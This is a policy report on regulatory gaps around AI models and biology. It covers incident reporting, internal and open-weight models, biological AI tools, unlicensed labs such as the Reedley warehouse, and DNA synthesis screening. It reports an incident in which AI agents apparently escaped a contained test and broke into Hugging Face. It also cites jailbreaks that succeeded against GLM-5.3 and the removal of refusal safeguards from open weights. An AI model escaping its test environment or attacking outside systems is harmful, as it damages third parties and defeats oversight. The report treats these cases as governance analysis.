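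Employees can tell a regulator what a company has left out of its answers. The AI Office runs a confidential tool for people who work with model providers, a complaint form for the public, and a channel for companies that build on someone else's model. Employees decide what to report and when, but they may know only part of what happened, and they risk their careers by reporting it. Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) asks the Commission to strengthen protection for outsiders who give it information. The draft rules cover AI systems, so they would not directly protect someone reporting on a frontier model.

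Reporters cannot compel anyone to answer, but they can publish within hours and do not need a legal definition of an incident. In the RubyGems case, the public learned that OpenAI had filed no formal report because a journalist asked. The AI Office already knew about the incident and was in touch with the company, so the coverage mainly helped outsiders judge whether the reporting system was working.

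### Models used only inside the company

About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to Wijk and colleagues. Nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, while the tests were under way.

OpenAI may have had a duty to tell the EU's AI Office about the incident only because a small share of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model. The AI Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model is on the market. That exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that nobody is sure how it applies when a model escapes from a test that was supposed to be contained. LawAI argues that a provider must report an incident if a released model contributed to it, even indirectly, and must then describe the other models involved.

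The American order has a similar gap. According to the text reproduced in *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026), developers are to discuss with the government whether models still under development count as covered. But the 30 days of access come before a planned release to trusted partners, so if nobody plans to release a model, there is no release date to count back from.

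California goes further than either. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every quarter. LawAI points out that a developer has to summarise only the assessments it chose to make, so one that looks less carefully also tells the state less. The law does not authorise the state to share these summaries, even with the federal government, which would have to deal with a threat to national security. Its incident rules apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and nobody outside OpenAI seems to know whether the research model passed that threshold.

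Arnold and Llerena expect AI companies' internal use of their own models to become more important. Developers are usually the first to use their best models, sometimes with fewer safeguards than customers get, and the gap between internal and public models may widen as companies use AI to speed up their research. Regular reports on internal models would help governments, provided the law sets a minimum for what each assessment must contain. Regular reporting would also spare companies a rush of assessments just before each release.

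The strongest reason for caution is that such reports would describe models that competitors and foreign spies badly want to know about, so a careless agency could do harm by collecting them. This risk is a good reason to keep the reports short and store them securely. It is a weaker reason to collect nothing, because the break-in harmed an outside company before the model mainly responsible was available to the public.

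### Startups that appear in no register

Regulators can be unaware of a startup even if it hides nothing. In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission only if its model poses systemic risk. Providers of smaller general-purpose models must keep documents but do not have to notify the Commission, and the EU's database of high-risk systems covers particular uses, such as recruitment, not model development in general. California has no list of developers either, and expects a developer to recognise that it has crossed the threshold.

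No reliable count of these firms seems to exist. The AI Office sent its requests to about 30 companies it already knew, so that figure is little help in estimating how many others exist. Investors' databases list many AI startups, but they mix firms that train models with the far larger number that put someone else's model into a product. TIC's en la Web notes that the requests concern companies that develop models or put them on the market, not small businesses that build on them. Cloud providers could give a better estimate because they know who rents large numbers of chips, though they don't always know what the chips are used for.

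Most AI startups probably pose little risk, and a government that tried to follow all of them would waste scarce staff time. The worrying ones are the few that give a small model a dangerous skill, for example by distilling a larger model or fine-tuning on biological data. If firms had to file a short form giving their name, a contact and the compute they used, officials would at least know whom to call. The form would not help with firms that ignore it or that need very little compute.

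For the others, the first warning may well come from a victim, as it did at Hugging Face. In that case, the responsible company had the staff and records to recognise its own agents and came forward within five days of Hugging Face's announcement. A startup with a handful of engineers might not keep such records, and a regulator that had never heard of the startup would not know to question it.

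## Open repositories and models that cannot be recalled

A drug maker can recall a dangerous drug because wholesalers and pharmacies keep records of what they bought. The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall it, because it cannot switch off the copies that people have downloaded. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says that a developer that releases weights permanently loses the ability to detect and stop misuse, repair the safeguards, choose who uses the model or withdraw it.

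### How officials lose control of a model

Officials worried about a closed model can go to one company, which has customers, contracts and usually a record of what people asked the model to do. With an open-weight model, they lose these points of control one at a time.

| Step | What happens | What officials lose |
|---|---|---|
| Posting | The developer uploads the weights to a repository | A point of sale, since there is often no payment or contract for a rule to govern |
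| Copying | Users download the weights, and some repost them elsewhere | The power to withdraw the model |
| Fine-tuning | A user trains the model further, sometimes to remove its safeguards | A known provider, because the original developer did not make the new version |
| Merging | A user combines the weights of several models, with little or no training | A clear line of descent from one developer |
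| Private use | Someone runs the model on their own machine | A log of use |

Copies of a model can outlast the original even when nobody is trying to evade anything. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted its Hugging Face page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image model. Users put up a mirror on the same site, as the licence allowed.

Tracing a model's ancestry is also laborious. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reconstructed which Hugging Face models derive from which, partly from annotations collected by hand. An uploader who wants to hide a model's origin can leave it out of the description.

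Governments keep some control over the use of models that cannot be recalled. A company that sells a service based on a modified model is as visible to regulators as any other company, and fraud is still illegal when the model used to commit it runs on a laptop. Private use is the hardest to control, because the first sign of it may be the harm it causes.

### Nearly three million models

Hugging Face had 2.96 million public models in August 2026, up from 2.43 million in January, according to theCUBE Research. That is more than 2,000 new models a day, far too many for any agency to examine.

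About 86% of these repositories have had fewer than 200 downloads, while 1.5%, or roughly 44,000, account for 99.2% of all downloads. Many of the models are also derived from a few families. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face report listing 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and 82,506 of Google's models. Users added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026.

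An agency could therefore learn a good deal by testing a few dozen base models before people build many others from them. But a model's popularity is a poor guide to its danger, because someone planning an attack needs only one download and Hugging Face cannot count copies shared elsewhere.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag by finding when a closed model first reached each open model's score on an index of many benchmarks. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

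The lag seems longer in cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report Epoch AI's October estimate of six to seven months in *The Epoch Brief*. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

The two estimates are closer than they look, because a lag grows every day until a better open model appears. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and reached 93 only because another 29 days passed. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, when its cyber lag would have been four or five months. Epoch AI's estimate also predates Kimi K3.1 Pro.

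The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Open models may look better on public tests because their developers have tuned them to those tests. The gap also seems wider on long tasks. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was four months behind on short cyber exercises but nearly seven months behind on simulated attacks with many steps. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025.

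AISI treats the lag as time to prepare, since defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get something similar without safeguards. Three months is too short to make a law, since the EU takes 17 months on average and even the hurried Omnibus took seven. In that time, an agency can do only what it already has the power and staff to do, such as test the closed model, warn hospitals and utilities, and press software makers to fix the flaws it finds. It gains more time if it sees closed models before their release, because companies may reach these scores earlier with private models, as Raschka notes.

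### Open models under the AI Act

The EU AI Act exempts providers of open-source general-purpose models from keeping technical documentation for the AI Office and from preparing information for companies that build on the model. It also exempts those outside the EU from appointing a representative there. All of these providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

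Under the Commission's guidelines, a downloadable model qualifies only if its licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, and its provider publishes the weights and does not charge for access. Freshfields, a law firm, calls these conditions stringent. Meta's Llama licence, for example, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, and the guidelines do not accept limits based on the number of users.

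The exemption ends if the model poses systemic risk. The provider then has all the duties of a closed developer, including testing the model and reducing its risks, although it can no longer alter the copies people have downloaded. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw or recall a model, but the provider of an open-weight model can do little more than take down its own page, so the Act's rules are most useful before release.

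Under the European Commission's test, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original, and it is then responsible only for its modification. Often nobody outside the original company knows how much compute the original took. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that the test then uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations if the original model poses systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² if it does not.

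Merging models takes almost no training compute, and removing safeguards takes little, so in most cases nobody becomes the provider of the altered version. The original developer is responsible for the original model. A company that builds the altered model into a high-risk product must still meet the obligations that apply to that product.

The United States has gone further in exempting open models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites anonymous sources who said the White House's voluntary testing framework does not apply to them. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, added that an exempt model might face review later if its abilities jumped. A review at that stage could inform defenders but could not keep the model from attackers. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as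 of October 2026, the United States had not banned Chinese open-weight models either.

### What a repository must do, and what removal achieves

In the EU, the Digital Services Act treats a site like Hugging Face as a hosting service. The site must let people report illegal content, deal with their reports and tell uploaders why it removed their content, but it has no general duty to search what users post. American copyright law has a similar system of notice and removal, and federal law otherwise shields platforms from most liability for users' uploads. A dangerous ability does not by itself make a model illegal in the EU or the United States, so what stays up usually depends on the site's own terms.

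Repositories can also ask users to identify themselves before they download a model. This gives investigators a list of names to start from, though the list does not include anyone who gets a copy from one of those users.

In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people. Users organised to save them, and by July more than 5,000 were on Hugging Face, the news site 404 Media reported. Many could produce sexual images of women who had not consented. A repository can block re-uploads of an identical file by comparing digital fingerprints, but even slight fine-tuning changes the fingerprint.

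Removing a model from the main sites probably still prevents a lot of casual misuse, such as a teenager making fake nudes of a classmate, because most people do not look beyond those sites. It does much less against a criminal group or a state, which may have saved the file on the day it was released.

### Biological AI models

Biological AI models learn from DNA, RNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and scientists use them to predict what a molecule will do or to design a new one. Many come from universities, which publish them openly like other research tools. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats these tools and the data behind them separately from general-purpose models, and warns that abilities once limited to state programmes are reaching new groups of people.

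Rules for general-purpose AI mostly do not cover biological models. Some protein-design tools have only a few million parameters. Evo 2, a very large DNA model that the nonprofit Arc Institute released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters. By the European Commission's formula, even its training compute was only about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, under a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Evo 2 probably does not count as general-purpose anyway, since it generates DNA. The AI Act also exempts models made solely for scientific research. The American reporting threshold for biological models no longer applies.

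Few developers of biological AI tools add their own safeguards. The 2026 International AI Safety Report cites a survey of 375 such tools in which only 3% had any. That figure overstates the risk, because many of these tools have little potential for misuse. A narrower study by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is more worrying. It assessed 57 leading tools in 2025 and put 13 in its highest category of concern, of which eight were fully open.

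Refusal training makes little sense for a model that does not converse, so most proposed safeguards concern the training data. Arc excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from Evo 2's training data, and the model handled such viruses poorly as a result. Other researchers later restored part of this ability by fine-tuning the model on publicly available viral genomes. They tested the model's predictions and did not make a virus.

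*Biological Data Governance in an Age of AI*, a 2026 *Science* article, proposes controlling the data itself. Most biological data would stay open, but researchers would need approval to use the small part that most directly links a pathogen's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads. The proposal can work better for results from future experiments than for old results, which have been on public servers for years. It would also slow some vaccine research, so the restricted category would need to be very small and the approvals quick.

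### The case for openness

Openness has large benefits, some of which depend on the permanence that worries regulators. AISI notes that users can run an open model privately and that no provider can change or discontinue it. The US government was able to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models because they ran on machines the company controlled. A hospital or a foreign ministry may reasonably prefer an open model because nobody can withdraw it.

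Poorer countries and small language communities also benefit from open models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on their phones without a signal, and a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with hardly any commercial market. Open models also hold prices down. One of AISI's simulated attacks cost about $85 to run on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro.

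The argument that open weights allow independent scrutiny is sound but often overstated. Researchers need the weights for some safety work, including AISI's own. But weights alone do not show what data a model learned from, and Mozilla found that none of 16 notable open releases disclosed enough about its training data to meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. Ai2 (2026), an American nonprofit, publishes its training data and intermediate versions of its models, which lets outsiders examine how an ability developed.

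Defenders also use open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Whether defenders gain as much as attackers depends on how quickly they can act. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before the fixes reached users. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Mozilla could use the same model to find flaws sooner, but it would still have to get each fix to some 200 million people.

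Irreversibility is therefore a weak objection to releasing most models. A cassava model is nowhere near the frontier, and neither are most of the models that students and small companies need. The objection is strong for a few difficult cases, the most capable open models and some specialised biological ones, because officials can end a mistaken delay after a few months but cannot undo a mistaken release. Delay also has drawbacks, especially if it leaves a handful of companies in control of the best systems, and these would grow if officials kept extending it.

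### What can still be done before release

Ordinary tests of an open model with its safeguards in place do little to predict how it will behave once someone removes them. A developer can also test the version that an attacker would make. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it fine-tuned one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and judged that the result stayed below its threshold for high risk.

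A developer can also offer the model as an online service before posting the weights, so that testers have time to find problems while the weights can still be held back. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot planned a ten-day gap for Kimi K3, though Moonshot gave no sign that this was for safety. Ten days is short for a government test. CAISI, for example, published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, the month after the weights came out.

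Safeguards built into the weights are included in every copy, but the common ones are weak. AISI says that people with the weights can often easily reverse refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Many attackers would not need to reverse it. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, while the same techniques failed against Claude models. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and keeps its weights private, but AISI also met little resistance from the open models it tested.

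Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better, at least for general-purpose models. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats before training models of about seven billion parameters. The models resisted learning the material during further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood, and their other abilities did not suffer. But the models could still use dangerous information that a user put in the prompt, and nobody knows how well the method would work on much larger models, which can infer more from the remaining text. Filtering is also poorly suited to preventing hacking, because models learn to attack software largely from the same code that teaches them to repair it.

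## Private and informal biology laboratories

A biology laboratory is easier to inspect than an AI model on someone's laptop, because it occupies a room and needs equipment and supplies. In the United States, however, federal officials may have no legal grounds to inspect it, because the rules mostly depend on which organisms a laboratory holds and who pays for its work.

### What triggers each American rule

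Anyone in the United States who holds a select agent, such as anthrax bacteria or Ebola virus, must register with the government and pass a background check, regardless of who funds the work. Anyone who knowingly holds one without registering can be imprisoned for up to five years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024), no other overarching federal law on laboratory safety and security has enforceable penalties.

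Other rules come with federal money. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research, has guidelines for work with engineered DNA and RNA. An institution that accepts NIH money for any such work must follow them in all of it. A separate federal policy covers the riskiest experiments on pathogens. A federal biosafety manual describes four levels of containment, from open benches at level 1 to the strictest precautions at level 4. The manual is only advice, though some agencies require grantees to follow it.

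Suppose a university team with an NIH grant and a startup funded only by investors both plan to make seasonal flu virus resistant to a drug. Meanwhile, a hobbyist in a garage puts a gene for a glowing protein into harmless bacteria.

| US rule | University | Startup | Garage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select agent law | Does not apply, because seasonal flu is not on the list | Does not apply, for the same reason | Does not apply |
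| NIH guidelines | Apply, so a local committee must review the work | Do not apply | Do not apply |
| 2026 policy on high-risk research | Bars federal money if the result could seriously harm society | Encourages the startup to review the work | Not aimed at such work |
| Biosafety manual | Often a condition of the grant | Advice | Advice |

A privately funded startup planning the same experiment as a federally funded university has duties to its employees under workplace safety law, but it needs no federal approval for the experiment. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector.

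### The new policy on high-risk research

In May 2024 the Biden administration combined several older policies on risky pathogen research into one, which was to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The office missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, told Reason (2025) there was no practical reason for the delay. NIH had suspended funding for the research in June, so scientists faced a pause of more than a year with no lasting rule to plan around.

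The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that could seriously harm society by changing a biological agent in any of seven ways, such as making it spread more easily or resist treatment. Agencies can still fund work with some potential to do this if a new independent panel finds that it falls outside the ban. The suspension continues until agencies have issued guidance and set up the reviews.

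The policy replaces a list-based approach with a test of what an experiment could do. It can catch dangerous work on an organism that nobody thought to list, but scientists must first recognise the danger in their own proposals. The panel may audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which scientists report no such danger. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

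Institutions that take federal life-science money must also report privately funded work of this kind every year. The policy only "strongly encourages" other institutions to set up similar oversight, and warns that failing to do so may affect their later eligibility for federal money. That warning has little force for a company that has never wanted a grant. The administration acknowledges in a footnote that stopping this research nationwide would require a new statute. According to PolicyRisk, the executive order had asked for a strategy on privately funded work, including proposed legislation, within 180 days. In July 2026 the administration was still leaving these questions to a working group.

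The policy also permits purely computational work, such as designing a new virus with an AI model, unless it involves a country or organisation of concern. The restrictions begin when a federally funded scientist proposes to make the virus.

### Nobody counts the laboratories

In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that no federal agency was responsible for tracking high-containment laboratories (biosafety levels 3 and 4) or for judging their combined risk. The number of level 3 laboratories registered to hold select agents had grown from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008. Nobody knew how many other level 3 laboratories worked only with organisms not on the select agent list.

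GAO has since repeated its call for a single body to evaluate these laboratories, including privately funded work on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. According to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), the government had not created such a body by December 2025. Yet federal departments had carried out 49 of GAO's 58 recommendations on pathogen research over the previous decade. Getting an agency to improve its own procedures is probably easier than finding one to take on a new problem.

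GAO's 2026 audit examined how the Department of Health and Human Services reviews the pathogen research it funds or conducts. The audit found that the reviews generally followed the federal biosafety manual and could lead officials to demand changes or refuse funding. By July 2025, NIH had sent four projects to the department's special review for enhanced pandemic pathogens. Researchers changed three of them, and the fourth received no money.

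GAO's criticism was that health agencies told other federal officials about the risks and safeguards in their projects but did not tell the public. FDA officials said that no rule required them to. The department neither agreed nor disagreed with GAO's recommendation to publish more. These findings are fairly reassuring about government-funded research, but GAO did not audit private laboratories.

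### The warehouse in Reedley

Jesalyn Harper enforces the building code in Reedley, a California farming town of about 26,000 people. In December 2022 she noticed a garden hose sticking out of a hole in the side of a supposedly vacant warehouse. Inside she found three women in lab coats, freezers, thousands of vials and about 1,000 mice, according to *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab*, a report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Some of the labels named diseases such as HIV.

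Jia Bei Zhu, a Chinese citizen wanted in Canada, ran the operation under a false name. The companies there sold COVID-19 and pregnancy tests and had moved from nearby Fresno after a fire and a threat of eviction.

Harper reported the warehouse to the county and the FBI. About two months later, the FBI told Harper that it had closed its inquiry because it believed the building contained no weapons of mass destruction. Local officials then obtained a warrant and searched the warehouse on 16 March 2023. Many of the vials were unlabeled or marked in a code that investigators never fully deciphered. A worker said the mice were engineered to catch and carry the COVID-19 virus, while a company representative wrote that they were valuable for research on immunity and cancer.

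Nobody has established what the pathogens were for. The committee thought they did not fit a biological weapons programme. Howell (2026) objects in *Two Illegal Biolabs Reveal Gaps in U.S. Biosecurity* that a state could use less lethal agents for small attacks, but accepts that Zhu may simply be an opportunistic criminal.

### Why the samples went untested

The House Select Committee on the CCP blames the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, for much of what followed. By its account, CDC staff refused to speak to local officials and hung up on them several times, until the local congressman, Jim Costa, stepped in. CDC staff then came and identified at least 20 potentially infectious agents by reading labels, but refused to test any samples, even when the city offered to pay. The committee's *Select Committee In-Depth Video Outlining Investigation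 into Biolab in Reedley, California* says they also missed a freezer labelled "Ebola" and, when local officials told them about it, replied that it did not need testing. Much of the material was destroyed before anyone could identify it.

A CDC official told Newsweek that the agency had responded to requests for help and had no authority to investigate or seize samples on its own. A committee spokesperson replied that the city's request and a court order had given the CDC all the authority it needed.

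The CDC is right that federal law gives it little power over a private laboratory that holds no select agents. But a lack of power to seize samples does not explain why it would not test samples that the city wanted it to take. Its approach was also circular, because the law would have applied if the freezer had contained Ebola virus, which is a select agent, and only a test could have shown whether it did.

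The city relied on an old local ordinance to act against the property. According to the Office of Rep. Jim Costa, the city and county paid $350,000 to clear the building and fought a $30 million lawsuit, since dismissed, over the destroyed materials.

### The prosecution and the Las Vegas house

Federal agents arrested Zhu in October 2023. In 2026 a jury convicted him on 12 counts, none of them for holding pathogens. The Business Journal's *Federal Jury Convicts Reedley Biolab Figure in COVID Test Fraud Scheme* (2026) lists nine counts of wire fraud or conspiracy to commit it, two concerning faulty and mislabelled medical devices, and one of lying to the FDA. Zhu's lawyers have asked for a new trial. The court set a hearing on that request for 16 November and sentencing for 14 December, according to KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026).

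Howell writes that investigators searched a house in Las Vegas in early 2026 after several visitors reported becoming "deathly ill". They found refrigerators, laboratory equipment and vials of unknown liquids. A company connected to Zhu owned the house, but Zhu had been in custody since 2023. His lawyer told Newsday that Zhu was not involved in any laboratory there.

Think Global Health's *Biosecurity's Blind Spot* reports that the garage held more than 1,200 samples, most of them too decayed to identify. Howell believes that Zhu kept the laboratory running from custody, but samples left to spoil at room temperature could equally mean that the garage was an abandoned store.

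On 9 November 2026, nearly four years after Harper noticed the hose, state health officials went to clear out what remained in the Reedley warehouse. KMJ's *Remaining Materials Inside Illegal Reedley Bio Lab To Be Destroyed Today* (2026) reports that they had needed a court's permission to destroy it. The laboratory was discovered through building rules and its operator was convicted under laws on fraud and medical devices, while biosafety rules played little part in either.

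### Community laboratories and home biology

Most people who do biology outside institutions have little in common with Zhu. The do-it-yourself biology movement took shape around 2008, when enthusiasts in the Boston area founded the DIYbio network. Genspace, one of the first community laboratories, opened in Brooklyn in 2010. Nobody keeps an official count, but directories have listed roughly a hundred groups worldwide. Members typically extract DNA from fruit, use DNA tests to check whether fish sold in shops is the species on the label, or make harmless bacteria glow.

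In 2013 the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, published a survey of amateur biologists. Only 8% of respondents worked exclusively at home, and most shared space with people who could see what they were doing. The respondents chose to take part, so the survey probably missed the most secretive amateurs.

In 2011, European and North American groups drew up codes of ethics that commit members to safety, openness and peaceful purposes. The codes are voluntary, and a group can do little to a member who breaks them except withdraw access to its laboratory.

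The FBI has also built ties with amateur biologists since about 2009. Its agents attended their meetings, and in 2012 it invited amateurs from several countries to a conference in California. It wanted them to know whom to call if a newcomer's plans seemed alarming. A heavier approach had gone badly in an earlier case. In 2004 the FBI investigated Steve Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo, New York, for bioterrorism after emergency workers saw laboratory equipment at his home. The bacteria found there were harmless. Prosecutors charged him with mail and wire fraud instead, and a judge dismissed the case in 2008.

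No publicly known outbreak or attack has come from a community laboratory. The best-known scares involve people who experimented on themselves, such as Josiah Zayner, who sells gene-editing kits and injected himself in 2017. California later required sellers of gene therapy kits to warn buyers not to use them on themselves. Community laboratories generally have no duty to report small accidents, which could easily go unrecorded, but the record so far suggests that the risk has been low.

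Other kinds of laboratory have caused worse harm. In 1984 members of a religious commune in Oregon obtained salmonella from a medical supplier, grew it in their own laboratory and put it in restaurant salad bars, and 751 people fell ill. Salmonella is still not a select agent. The FBI attributed the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 to a scientist at an army laboratory. A person's intentions and skill seem to matter more than whether the work happens in a garage, although better tools could give amateurs abilities they have so far lacked.

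### How Germany licenses the work

Germany's Genetic Engineering Act allows genetic engineering only in facilities that the authorities know about. Operators must notify the authorities of the lowest-risk work, obtain a licence for the highest-risk work, and have a qualified project leader and a biosafety officer. The Infection Protection Act generally requires a permit to keep or work with human pathogens. Both laws apply regardless of who funds the work.

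The university and the startup in the example could probably both do their flu experiment in Germany, with the same paperwork. The hobbyist could not legally make glowing bacteria in the garage. In 2017 a federal agency reminded German hobbyists that such work could bring a fine of up to €50,000. In a case like Reedley, German officials could have acted against the unlicensed pathogens without having to prove fraud over test kits.

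Licensing also gave German officials a reason to check what amateurs were buying. In 2017 Bavarian authorities tested gene-editing kits from Zayner's company and found bacteria that can cause disease. The EU's disease control agency judged that users had a low risk of infection.

A licence requirement does little to stop someone who already intends to commit a serious crime. In 2018 police in Cologne arrested a man who had made the poison ricin in his flat from castor beans bought online. They reportedly acted on a foreign intelligence tip about the purchases. Serious incidents are too rare in either country to show whether Germany's system makes it safer than the United States, but it clearly gives hobbyists less freedom.

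### The streetlight effect and a single agency

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026), Sam Weiss Evans argues that American agencies notice only the dangers their existing tools can address. He calls this the streetlight effect, after the habit of searching where the light is best. The select agent programme, for instance, leads researchers who use no listed agents to think their work raises no security concerns. Officials who administer export controls overlook dangers that such controls cannot reduce, and those who administer NIH's guidelines overlook laboratories that receive no federal money.

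The FBI's decision in Reedley fits this pattern well. Agents looked for weapons of mass destruction, believed there were none and closed the inquiry, although the building was full of unidentified vials. The CDC's conduct fits less well, because the agency had laboratories that could test samples but chose not to use them.

Evans proposes a single body that would identify dangers before choosing tools, cover privately funded work, and test new rules on a small scale before applying them widely. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which includes four members of Congress, unanimously recommended a consolidated body in 2025. A bill introduced in 2026, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, would require the White House to find gaps in the current system and plan how to consolidate it. Evans accepts that this might not lead to a new agency.

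Reform could also reduce paperwork. *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (2025), from Texas A&M's Bush School, finds excessive requirements in some areas and major gaps in others. A separate agency would also have an advantage over the health department, which now funds much of the research it oversees.

Merging offices into a single agency could take years and drive away experienced staff, and the whole government would miss whatever that agency overlooked. The agency would have only as much power over private laboratories as Congress gave it. Evans estimates that such a body could have set up checks on synthetic DNA orders in 18 months instead of two decades, but nobody can test that claim, and it seems optimistic given how long American rules usually take.

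GAO's proposal is more modest, since its single body would evaluate high-containment laboratories without necessarily regulating them. Such a body would be cheaper and quicker to create, but it would not have given Harper anyone with a duty to test the vials. Two bills prompted by Reedley partly address this gap. One would create a federal team to respond to suspicious high-containment laboratories, and the other would train local officials to recognise them. In March 2026, Howell was still urging Congress to pass both.

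*Getting Serious About Improving Biosafety*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, favours education over new rules because concerns have tended to come from scientists who noticed something odd. Relying on scientists to raise concerns is plausible in a university, where colleagues and students see one another's work, but less so in a warehouse whose workers depend on the owner for their pay.

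### What registering every laboratory would cost

A register of research laboratories would be feasible, because the United States already has a similar one for laboratories that test human samples for medical purposes. Under a 1988 law, roughly 300,000 such laboratories hold federal certificates. Most do only simple tests, pay about $250 every two years and are seldom inspected.

Inspections would cost much more than the register. Suppose, for illustration, that there were 50,000 laboratories, that one inspector could visit 50 a year, and that each inspector cost $200,000 a year. Visiting every laboratory once every five years would take 200 inspectors and cost $40 million a year. Visiting only the 2,000 riskiest every year would take 40 inspectors and cost $8 million a year.

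The rule would also burden laboratories. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Protect Against the Harms of Biotechnology* already criticizes unwieldy procedures, and another form would add to them. Hobbyists might stop using shared laboratories, where other people can see them, and work alone at home. A complete list of who keeps which pathogens would be useful to a thief. These problems would shrink considerably if the rule covered only people who keep or engineer pathogens.

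The experience of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suggests that industry could cope with regulation. The city has regulated work with recombinant DNA since 1977, including in private companies, and has since become one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. But Harvard and MIT attract companies to Cambridge, so other places might find it harder to impose such rules without losing business.

Zhu would be unlikely to have registered honestly, because he was already living under a false name. A register would help more if suppliers had to check it before selling a pathogen. Howell reports that Zhu and his associates bought pathogens from accredited American suppliers, so this check might have stopped the sales or left a record of them years before the laboratory was discovered.

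## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories that need a particular gene often order it online from a supplier of synthetic DNA. Checking orders at the supplier covers hobbyists as well as universities, without officials having to visit either. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* puts the number of known suppliers worldwide at more than 700, which is a lot to supervise but far fewer than the laboratories they serve. Before the DNA exists, a supplier also knows details that an inspector would struggle to find out, such as the exact sequence and the customer's address. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describe synthesis as the key point for intercepting misuse, because it is where a sequence on a computer becomes physical material.

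Screening DNA orders does not stop people from obtaining dangerous organisms in other ways. Jia Bei Zhu, who ran the Reedley laboratory, bought pathogens from suppliers, so screening would probably not have stopped him.

### How a supplier checks an order

In November 2009 five DNA companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common protocol with four steps for each order. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) describe the protocol in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*.

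1. Customer check. The supplier takes the customer's institution, address and contact details, and compares the name with government lists. A customer who wants DNA from a regulated pathogen must also explain its intended use, and the supplier verifies that customer independently.
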